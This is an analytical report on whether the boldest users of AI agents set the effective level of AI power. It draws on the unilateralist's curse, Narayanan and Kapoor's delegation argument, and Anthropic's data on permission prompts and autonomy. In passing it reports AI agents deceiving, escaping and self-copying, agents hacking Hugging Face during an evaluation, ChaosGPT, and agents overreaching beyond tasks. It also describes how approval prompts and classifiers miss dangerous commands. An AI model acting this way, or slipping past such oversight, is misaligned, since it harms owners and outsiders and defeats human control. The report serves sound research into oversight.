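# The least cautious delegator: whether the boldest users set the effective level of AI power

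## The claim that careful delegation limits AI's power

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as give answers. How much power such agents will come to hold is a central dispute about AI risk. One optimistic argument is that however capable AI systems become, they gain power only as far as people give them authority, and people with something to lose will do that slowly. Critics reply that some people are less cautious than others. A hobbyist, a startup or someone running a downloaded model at home may give an agent authority that a bank or a hospital would refuse it. If one such decision can cause widespread damage, everyone else's caution may not help much.

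Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made a widely read case for the optimistic answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI may transform society as much as electricity did, but that this will take decades because people have to build products on it and then reorganise their work around those products. As part of this thesis, they argue that AI's power stays limited because people choose how much authority to hand over. This report calls that argument the delegation check.

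### One model, with and without a bank login

Suppose a person asks a chat assistant how to get a better return on their savings. The model compares types of account and drafts a message to the bank, but the money stays where it is until the person acts. Now suppose the same person connects the model to software that can operate a web browser, enters the account login and asks for the best return available. The model reads the balance, chooses a product, fills in the form, confirms the transfer, checks the result and moves on to the next step. Programmers call the added software a scaffold. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that gives a model memory, access to tools and contact with its surroundings.

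The model's capability, meaning what it can do if someone gives it the means, is the same in both cases, but its power has grown. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and the agent with the login can modify a bank balance. The person who set it to work and supplied the login is its delegator, a role that a company or a public body can also fill. Delegators choose how much power to hand over. This one could have supplied a login that only shows the balance, or told the agent to get approval before each transfer.

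### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they question the inference that humans will therefore lose control. They divide that inference into two steps, from rising capability to more powerful AI systems, and from rising power to people losing control. Writers who expect superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power one way or another. They therefore concentrate on alignment, which means making a system act as its developers and users intend, so that its power does no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at the first step, by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

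Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power partly on historical grounds. Modern humans differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. By the same reasoning, a very able model with no accounts, tools or authority can do little. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model does not gain access to a bank account by becoming more capable, though this holds only while the owner's permission is the only way to get in.

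The claim also rests on a premise about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI's help, and they think control is much more tractable if so, especially if AI never becomes superhuman at persuasion. Persuasion matters because an owner's judgement would do little to limit a system that could talk the owner into granting it wider access. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, disagrees. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), it sees no reason to think such skills are capped at the human level, and it expects control without alignment to work only for an early period, while AI remains close to human ability.

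Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep power away from a capable system without approving its every action. They think requiring such approval usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe system without a reviewer takes the business. They prefer controls that engineers and security staff already use. Under the principle of least privilege, the savings agent's login would open only one account. A circuit breaker would halt all transfers once they passed a set total. The bank could make transfers reversible for a day, and a simpler program could watch for odd payments and alert a person. The delegator has to install all of these controls except the bank's own.

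### Why delegators would hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main limit on how much control people give AI. They see a constant temptation to save labour by handing an agent a whole task, but each such step leaves people less able to see and correct what the system is doing. They expect the resulting risks to discourage people from ceding too much control. For example, a company whose agent pays the wrong suppliers for a week has a strong reason to revoke its access to the payment system. They therefore predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They want regulation to strengthen the incentive to keep control, and they concede that markets have sometimes failed to provide it.

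This limit depends on delegators bearing the losses their agents cause. A firm will rein in an agent that loses it money, but it has less reason to rein in one that mainly costs other people money. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they attribute past races to the bottom on safety, from steamboats to meatpacking, to companies that pushed the consequences of poor safety onto others.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect trust to grow by stages. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. This is their reply to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to live. They ask the reader to consider a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the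 order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners will then shut it down and redesign it, so a system with that flaw would never gain access to the world's resources.

Trials of this kind reveal incompetence more easily than deception. A system might behave well while the stakes are low and stop doing so once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they regard it as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and during deployment. Developers can examine the inside of their own systems and use other AI to look for deception. Whether that will be enough is disputed. In any case, trials depend on a delegator who runs them, looks at the results and is willing to withdraw the system.

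### Delegators that are not organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor call the staged trial "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology." The objection is that individuals lack the checks that organisations have. Organisations run pilots, answer to auditors and employ people whose job is to refuse risky proposals. Someone who installs an agent on a home computer can give it their full login on the first day, and no colleague will ask why. If the agent makes a mess, they may lose some savings or just find it funny, so a hobbyist can tolerate an error rate that would ruin a commercial service.

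The AI Futures Project has published a similar objection. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones will determine the speed of adoption. Its main example is medicine. Even the boldest hospital goes through meetings, contracts and training sessions when it buys a prediction tool, whereas doctors simply opened ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decision-making, mostly without any institution having decided that they should.

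Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. This is so far below the 76% in the other survey that the two probably asked different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asking for a second opinion well-founded, because even an unreliable system can help find errors. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a machine.

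Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about delegation. A doctor who reads a chatbot's comments on a treatment plan still makes the decision, so the use of AI has spread without a shift in authority. The AI Futures Project was also writing about the speed of adoption, not power, and the adopters it considers most important are AI companies, governments and the military, not hobbyists. But the reply does little to address private owners. Malpractice law and professional codes bind doctors, and device regulation covers medical equipment, but none of these applies to a private person who gives an agent an email account and a credit card.

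Some of the two authors' later work points the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which mainly argues for making society more resilient, notes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. This refers to deliberate misuse, but a careless owner with no bad intentions skips the same process. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again stressed the many bottlenecks between rising capability and its effects, good or bad, especially for anyone who wants to integrate AI into the economy and get something useful out of it. That qualification matters because a business needs many things to go right before an agent is worth using, while an owner who is merely curious needs far fewer.

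### The inconspicuous deployer

Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw the small, careless delegator. One reason they give for why their optimism about accidents might fail is a control failure by "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" whose agent escapes and copies itself, which they allow might lead to catastrophic risk. They class this as a misalignment risk and argue, as they do for misalignment in general, that the main defences belong downstream, outside the model. They say operators should harden critical infrastructure and improve cybersecurity, and institutions should keep the controls they already place on consequential decisions, such as financial controls.

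Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate such defences with phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A model that helps to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training do not depend on who or what wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that the same defences would obstruct a misaligned agent. They also regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

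This answer changes the argument. In the rest of the case, restraint comes largely from delegators, who decline to hand over too much. Here the delegator has already handed over too much, and restraint has to come from banks, software maintainers and infrastructure operators who had no say in the decision. Their defences may well be enough, but that is a separate claim, and its truth depends on how good those defences are, regardless of how prudent people are.

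The essay's categories also fit careless delegation only loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor define a misaligned system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and misuse as involving a user who means harm. An owner who tells an agent to make as much money as it can, does not watch it and does not much mind how it does so means no harm and may get roughly what they asked for. "Accident" seems the nearest category, but Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the primary responsibility for accidents, and the deployer in this case is the careless owner.

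In the 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This median is across possible futures and does not specify how much delegators differ within any one of them, so such a forecast could be sound and still allow for a disaster that began with one owner. After hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to safety at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seeking a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

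Suppose nearly every delegator behaves as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a few give their agents full logins, open-ended goals and no supervision. Does the argument fail at the business case for control, the trial in minor tasks, or the defences that other people maintain?

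## When one bold actor decides for everyone

A few careless owners matter most when a single decision can cause a result that everyone else has to live with. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Other landowners' restraint did not prevent this, because one release was enough to cause it.

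Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many independent actors can take an action that affects them all, someone will take it more often than is good for the group. This happens even if every actor means well and judges as carefully as the rest. The objection to the delegation check has the same structure, with careless owners in place of Austin and AI agents in place of rabbits, so the conditions the curse requires matter here too.

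### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose N people could each carry out the same project. Nobody knows its true value to the whole group, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each person estimates V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

Now suppose the project is harmful, so V* is negative. A person will go ahead only if their error is larger than −V*, which is the amount needed to lift the estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One person then rightly holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, the probability that all N people hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one person acts:

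P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A value of −1 then means a harm about as large as a typical error of judgement. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead with such a project. With four people the chance that someone does so is 50%, and with five it is 58%. The formula gives these values for larger groups and worse projects:

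| Number of actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74% |

At a value of −3, one person would make the mistake about once in 740 cases, but at least one of a thousand such people will probably make it. A popular AI product has far more than a thousand users.

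The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth while its highest estimate moves further away. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has probably overrated the prize. Errors matter much less when a project is good, since it goes ahead as long as one person sees the benefit, even if a few others are overcautious. The curse is also milder when people can undo the action, though undoing it takes effort and the harm may spread before anyone notices.

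*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a proof that the probability of a wrong act rises towards certainty as N grows. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the project is worse than that limit, because then nobody will misjudge it badly enough to act, however many people there are. Some uses of an AI agent may be so plainly disastrous that no well-meaning owner would try them. Owners who do not mean well, or who give the matter no thought, might still do so, but the model does not cover either group.

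### What well-meaning actors can do

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They call this the principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it.

The simplest remedy is to share data and reasoning. In the model, if five people average their estimates and act on the result, the chance of wrongly going ahead with an action whose value is −1 falls from 58% to about 1%. But sharing takes time, the people involved may not know of each other, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. People also keep disagreeing after hearing all the same facts.

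Someone who cannot consult the others can still reason about what they would do. That person's decision makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, in which case they are probably the most optimistic person in the group. They should therefore act only if their estimate of the project's value exceeds a threshold set above zero, much as a sensible bidder offers less than they think the prize is worth. If true values and errors in estimating them both follow the standard bell curve, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to about 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation, because real benefits and harms seldom come as single numbers.

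The remaining approach is to leave the decision to an institution or a vote while keeping one's own opinion. A majority vote among five people reduces the 58% risk to about 3%. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce it to one person's 16%. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. Where a vote is impossible, people can imagine one and act only if they expect most of the others would be in favour.

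Each of these methods depends on everyone following it. If three of the four actors adopt the threshold of 1 and the fourth ignores it, the risk rises from 9% to about 21%. This is a serious problem for anonymous users of AI agents. Discussion reaches only people who read the same forums, and a vote would have no list of voters and no way to bind the losers. The threshold seems the most suitable because users don't have to contact each other, only estimate roughly how many others could do the same thing, but it still works only on users who choose to follow it.

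An institution can restrain actors if it has some power over them. A law can do this within a country, but between countries one actor can still decide for everyone, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. An informal autonomy norm, which is a group of users' shared view of how much an agent may do unsupervised, has even less power over someone who belongs to no group.

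### A button that strangers could press

The web forum LessWrong has run something close to a test of this. Each September it commemorates Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The organisers give some users launch codes that can take down the site's front page, and hope that nobody will use them. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020) reports that 125 users received codes in 2019 and 270 in 2020, when the recipients included many more pseudonymous users whom the organiser had never met. One of the 270 took the page down after about three hours, according to a comment on *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022). *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) reports that 200 people across LessWrong and a partner forum had codes in 2021, and both sites stayed up.

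In 2022 the organisers made the button anonymous and let more people use it as the day went on. At first users needed more than 2,300 karma, the points that members award each other for good contributions, but the requirement fell steadily. The front page went down after about 21 and a half hours. By then the requirement was 200, and *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* counts 1,504 users who could have pressed the button. A programming error had already let a user with no karma take down the page on the first evening. In a poll, members overwhelmingly said that people should not press the button.

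These results fit the model, in which an action that most of a group disapproves of will still happen if enough people are able to take it. But they do not isolate the effect of numbers, because the people who gained access late in 2022 were also less established members, and anonymity was new that year. About 335 users with at least 300 karma were active that day and the page stayed up, but one of them may have waited until the requirement was lower to avoid suspicion. The stakes were trivial, so whoever pressed the button may have found it funny. If so, they were not making an honest mistake about the common good, and neither better information nor a higher threshold would have stopped them.

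### Whether acting alone usually does harm

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. It is not clear that the world would be better off if people in the past had followed the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote. In the 2013 version, they add Galileo, who would have had to obey the Church, and admit that this implication is embarrassing.

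They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by encouraging people to act alone. Or humanity may have been lucky, because many separate gambles on science amounted to one large bet that happened to pay off. If it was luck, people today should still be more cautious about acting alone. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and that deference persists, removing the curse could make matters worse.

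*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the deference does persist, because people conform by instinct and groups punish dissenters. It adds that better ways of doing things are hard to find, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount without meaning to. Readers of the LessWrong essay replied that Ellsberg's colleagues were poor judges of the common good, since many had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed. They also argued that technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse, so a habit that worked in the past may stop working.

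The argument from social pressure is weak for AI agents, because pressure to conform requires someone to notice, and others may never know what permissions a person gives to software at home. The demand for specific harms is fairer, because most of what a bold owner does with an agent affects hardly anyone else, and some bold owners will discover uses that careful people later adopt.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society already copes with the problem in many areas. In his example, a researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug, and sees signs of possible side effects, should still pass the drug on for testing because the later stages exist largely to catch such dangers. Similarly, an economy benefits from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas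 fail. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

For AI agents, those later stages correspond to the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as bank controls and mail filters. But a program that an agent runs on its owner's computer may not go through any outside check. So whether society has the problem under control depends on what the agent is doing.

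Armstrong also worries more about large companies than small ones. A large company can bring a product to a vast number of people at once, and if the product is popular, governments will struggle to regulate it away afterwards. Governments can deal with a small company's product more easily. By this reasoning, a hobbyist's agent should be the least worrying, but only if it does its damage slowly enough for a regulator to respond.

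### Where AI delegation departs from the model

The model assumes that one act is enough to produce the whole effect, which isn't true of most decisions to trust an AI agent. If an owner lets an agent manage their email and it deletes everything, other people still have their messages. Refusing to hand over an inbox protects it even if a thousand other owners hand over theirs. The model does apply when an agent can do something with shared consequences, such as spreading copies of itself or disabling a service that many people use. It also fits the publication of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer's supervision, because one release makes it available to everybody. But the decisive actor is then the developer, and the owners who later give the released model access to their accounts make separate decisions.

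The assumption that everyone seeks the common good also fails. People generally delegate to agents to save time or make money. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested people may overestimate how much an action will benefit them, or may judge the benefit correctly and harm others anyway. Sharing information can help only with the first error. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another motive among competing AI developers, who may race because they fear a less careful rival.

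In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2015) analysed what happens when self-interested actors make no errors. His example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost about eight billion dollars a year, which is low enough for one country to do it alone. Suppose five countries of equal population want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of cooling. They share one atmosphere, so if none of them can undo what another has done, they will all get 10. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the "free driver."

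He suggests that countries vote on the level. If one unit too much does three times as much harm as one unit too little, the best rule in his model requires three quarters of the votes for any increase. The five countries would then stop at 2, because four support the move from 1 to 2 but only three support the move from 2 to 3.

Laboratory results support the prediction. Tavoni (2020) reports in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* that participants pushed geoengineering above the level that would have been best for the group. Letting them counteract one another led to heavy further losses. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues model a gentler response, in which other countries cut emissions further so that the free driver has less reason to act. The equivalent for AI would be to offer a convenient agent with good safeguards, so that fewer people want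 one without them.

Weitzman's result depends on everyone sharing one level of cooling, whereas each owner of an AI agent can choose a different level of autonomy. A hospital can still require approval for each action its agent takes, even if someone else lets an agent act without supervision. The free driver's preference prevails only over what they share with the hospital, such as the security of the internet.

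Some owners have worse motives than self-interest. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, someone used it to build ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent instructed to destroy humanity. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets to win people over. Very little happened, because the model lacked the capability and access the task required. Agents have become much more capable since then, so this failure is little comfort, but it shows that an owner's boldness cannot make up for a lack of capability or access.

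AI users' errors are correlated, because people read the same reviews, install the same products and keep the default settings. In the model, shared errors make it less likely that anyone acts wrongly. If four actors are considering a project worth −1 and half the variation in their errors is shared, there is a 37% chance that at least one will wrongly act, compared with 50% if their errors are independent. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16%, regardless of how many actors there are. But when the shared judgement is wrong, many people act on it together. For example, a company that sells an agent with approval requests switched off has made that choice for every customer who never opens the settings menu. Where many customers keep the defaults, those of the most popular product may matter more than the boldest individual.

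### Three meanings of the effective level

Whether the boldest delegator sets the effective level of AI power depends on how individual decisions combine. Economists distinguish three cases for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Contributions may add up, as when people donate to a fund. In a weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines the outcome, as when a flood wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section. In a best-shot case, the largest contribution determines it, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and a single success is enough. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people in experiments were least inclined to leave the work to others in the weakest-link case and most inclined in the best-shot case, as theory predicted.

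The effective level can mean the most autonomy that any agent holds. This is a best-shot quantity, meaning that the highest single value sets it, so the boldest delegator decides it and nobody else can lower it by being careful. It is also a poor guide to danger, because a hobbyist may set the record by giving an agent full control of everything they own, and that agent would still control only one person's possessions.

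A second meaning is the total power that all agents hold, which is roughly the sum of what each user grants. Suppose a million people each let an agent spend $100, while one bold owner lets an agent spend $50,000. The total is about $100 million, and the bold owner accounts for about 0.05% of it. Ordinary users and large organisations largely determine such a total, so it matters here that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to delegate slowly. The boldest users could dominate the total only if there were a great many of them or if each granted vastly more than other people do.

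The objection is strongest on a third meaning, the harm that one agent can do to outsiders. For outsiders, the caution of owners is a weakest-link good, because a thousand careful owners give no protection against one careless owner. But while the boldest owner may determine whether an agent tries something dangerous, the defences of banks, websites and other people determine how far it gets. How those defences combine depends on the agent's goal. To take money from a particular bank, an agent has to get past that bank's controls, whereas to run a copy of itself on any unprotected computer, it has to find only one.

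Careful organisations can limit their exposure to other people's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends that in open environments, where an organisation's agent deals with unknown parties that may follow none of the same rules, it should treat every such party as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems. The framework also notes that an organisation can decide to stay out. A company that does so loses any business it could have done there, and it still depends on electricity, payments and internet services that a stranger's agent might disrupt.

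## How much autonomy people and firms actually grant

Most public evidence on how far people trust AI agents comes from software development, because programmers adopted agents early and vendors keep records of how people use their products. The largest data sets belong to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, works on the user's computer. Until August 2026, the default setting was what Anthropic calls manual mode, in which the agent asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. Users can tell it to stop asking about one kind of command, or switch to bypass mode, in which it acts without asking for approval of individual actions.

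### A short median and a long tail

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes, about sixty times the median, in early January 2026.

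The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people who had spent the holidays on hobby projects went back to more narrowly defined work. If the second explanation is right, the same people give an agent more freedom on hobby projects than at work. Because the percentile is calculated over turns rather than people, it doesn't show whether a few enthusiasts account for most of the long turns or thousands of users each tried one.

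The increase was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it along with better models. It also argues that people grant less autonomy than the models could handle. The research organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the delegation check would predict this gap.

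Time is a poor measure of an agent's power. An agent that spends 45 minutes testing a copy of a program has less power than one that spends two seconds on a bank transfer. Anthropic's second source of data, a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude, comes closer to measuring power. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Because privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, Claude classified them. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic regards the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, since Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

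Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and an irreversible action can be as ordinary as an email to a customer. Few groups of actions combined high risk with high autonomy, and many of the riskiest looked like security tests. Claude gave agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit a score of 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

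To protect privacy, Anthropic also leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform. If a handful of customers gave an agent an unusual and dangerous power, the published results would not include it. The data is therefore much better evidence about typical delegators than about the boldest ones.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

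Trust grew in stages, broadly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The growth in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, the most common was a user supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are improving the work rather than guarding against harm. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Some of the rise in automatic approval may be a selection effect, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

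Some of the restraint comes from the model. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask. An owner who chooses a model without such training loses that restraint, even if they monitor the model closely.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures autonomy differently, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Sessions in which the person seemed to be a novice at the task averaged about five actions per instruction, compared with 12 for experts. This suggests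 that the people who hand over the most coding work at a time tend to understand it best. But the study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, meaning nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works, and the least supervised agents are likely to be found there.

### What approval prompts catch

A permission request protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the work plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they are paying attention.

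Many users had reduced the number of permission requests or stopped them altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The 62% includes both people who silenced requests for one harmless command and people who turned off every request. The share of sessions started in bypass mode is clearer evidence of boldness, but heavy users count for more in it because they have more sessions.

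Anthropic also tested how well people review the requests they do see. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

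In this test, people who could refuse a dangerous command let 910 of 1,053 through, while bypass mode would have let them all through. Keeping approval prompts on may therefore give little more protection than turning them off. If so, counting only sessions in bypass mode underestimates how many agents work without meaningful supervision. Prompts may still help in ways the test did not measure, by slowing the agent down and showing an attentive user what it is doing.

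Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate classifier model blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so combining the two reviews would still have let 110 through. A user who stops approving individual actions can therefore be safer than one who insists on approving them, if something better reviews them instead.

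Anthropic had an interest in these results. It published them to justify making auto mode the default, and its product gets more done when it stops less often. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because the files were not theirs. Anthropic's evidence from real work points the same way but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic seems to act on its findings, since staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

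### Tests from outside the company

Other tests found people much more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of these unnecessary actions and allowed 94% of the required ones.

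Their caution depended on the action. When asked about each one, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, and about 35% let the agent read private messages, read bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet. Only 21% allowed it to announce publicly that they were travelling. The plain-language descriptions were probably easier to judge than a shell command. As in Anthropic's experiment, nobody's real money or data were at risk.

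Yan asked another group to set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. They felt as much in control as the other participants. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so assignment was not fully random, but the result suggests that people's stated rules are a poor guide to what they will allow.

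A browser game produced a similar catch rate with a far larger and less controlled sample. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports over 40,000 runs in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% approved everything. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went outside the task, for example to read stored passwords or keys. They most often missed a command to run an innocently named script. The danger was in the script rather than the wording of the command, and 64.7% approved it even though the log above it showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

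Threats made up about a third of the commands in the game and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. People may stop looking when almost everything is harmless, but the comparison cannot prove this because the three groups also differed in their tasks, their skills and what they knew about the purpose of the test. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's low figure is more relevant than the other two, even though the company has an interest in it.

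### What users say and what their settings allow

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

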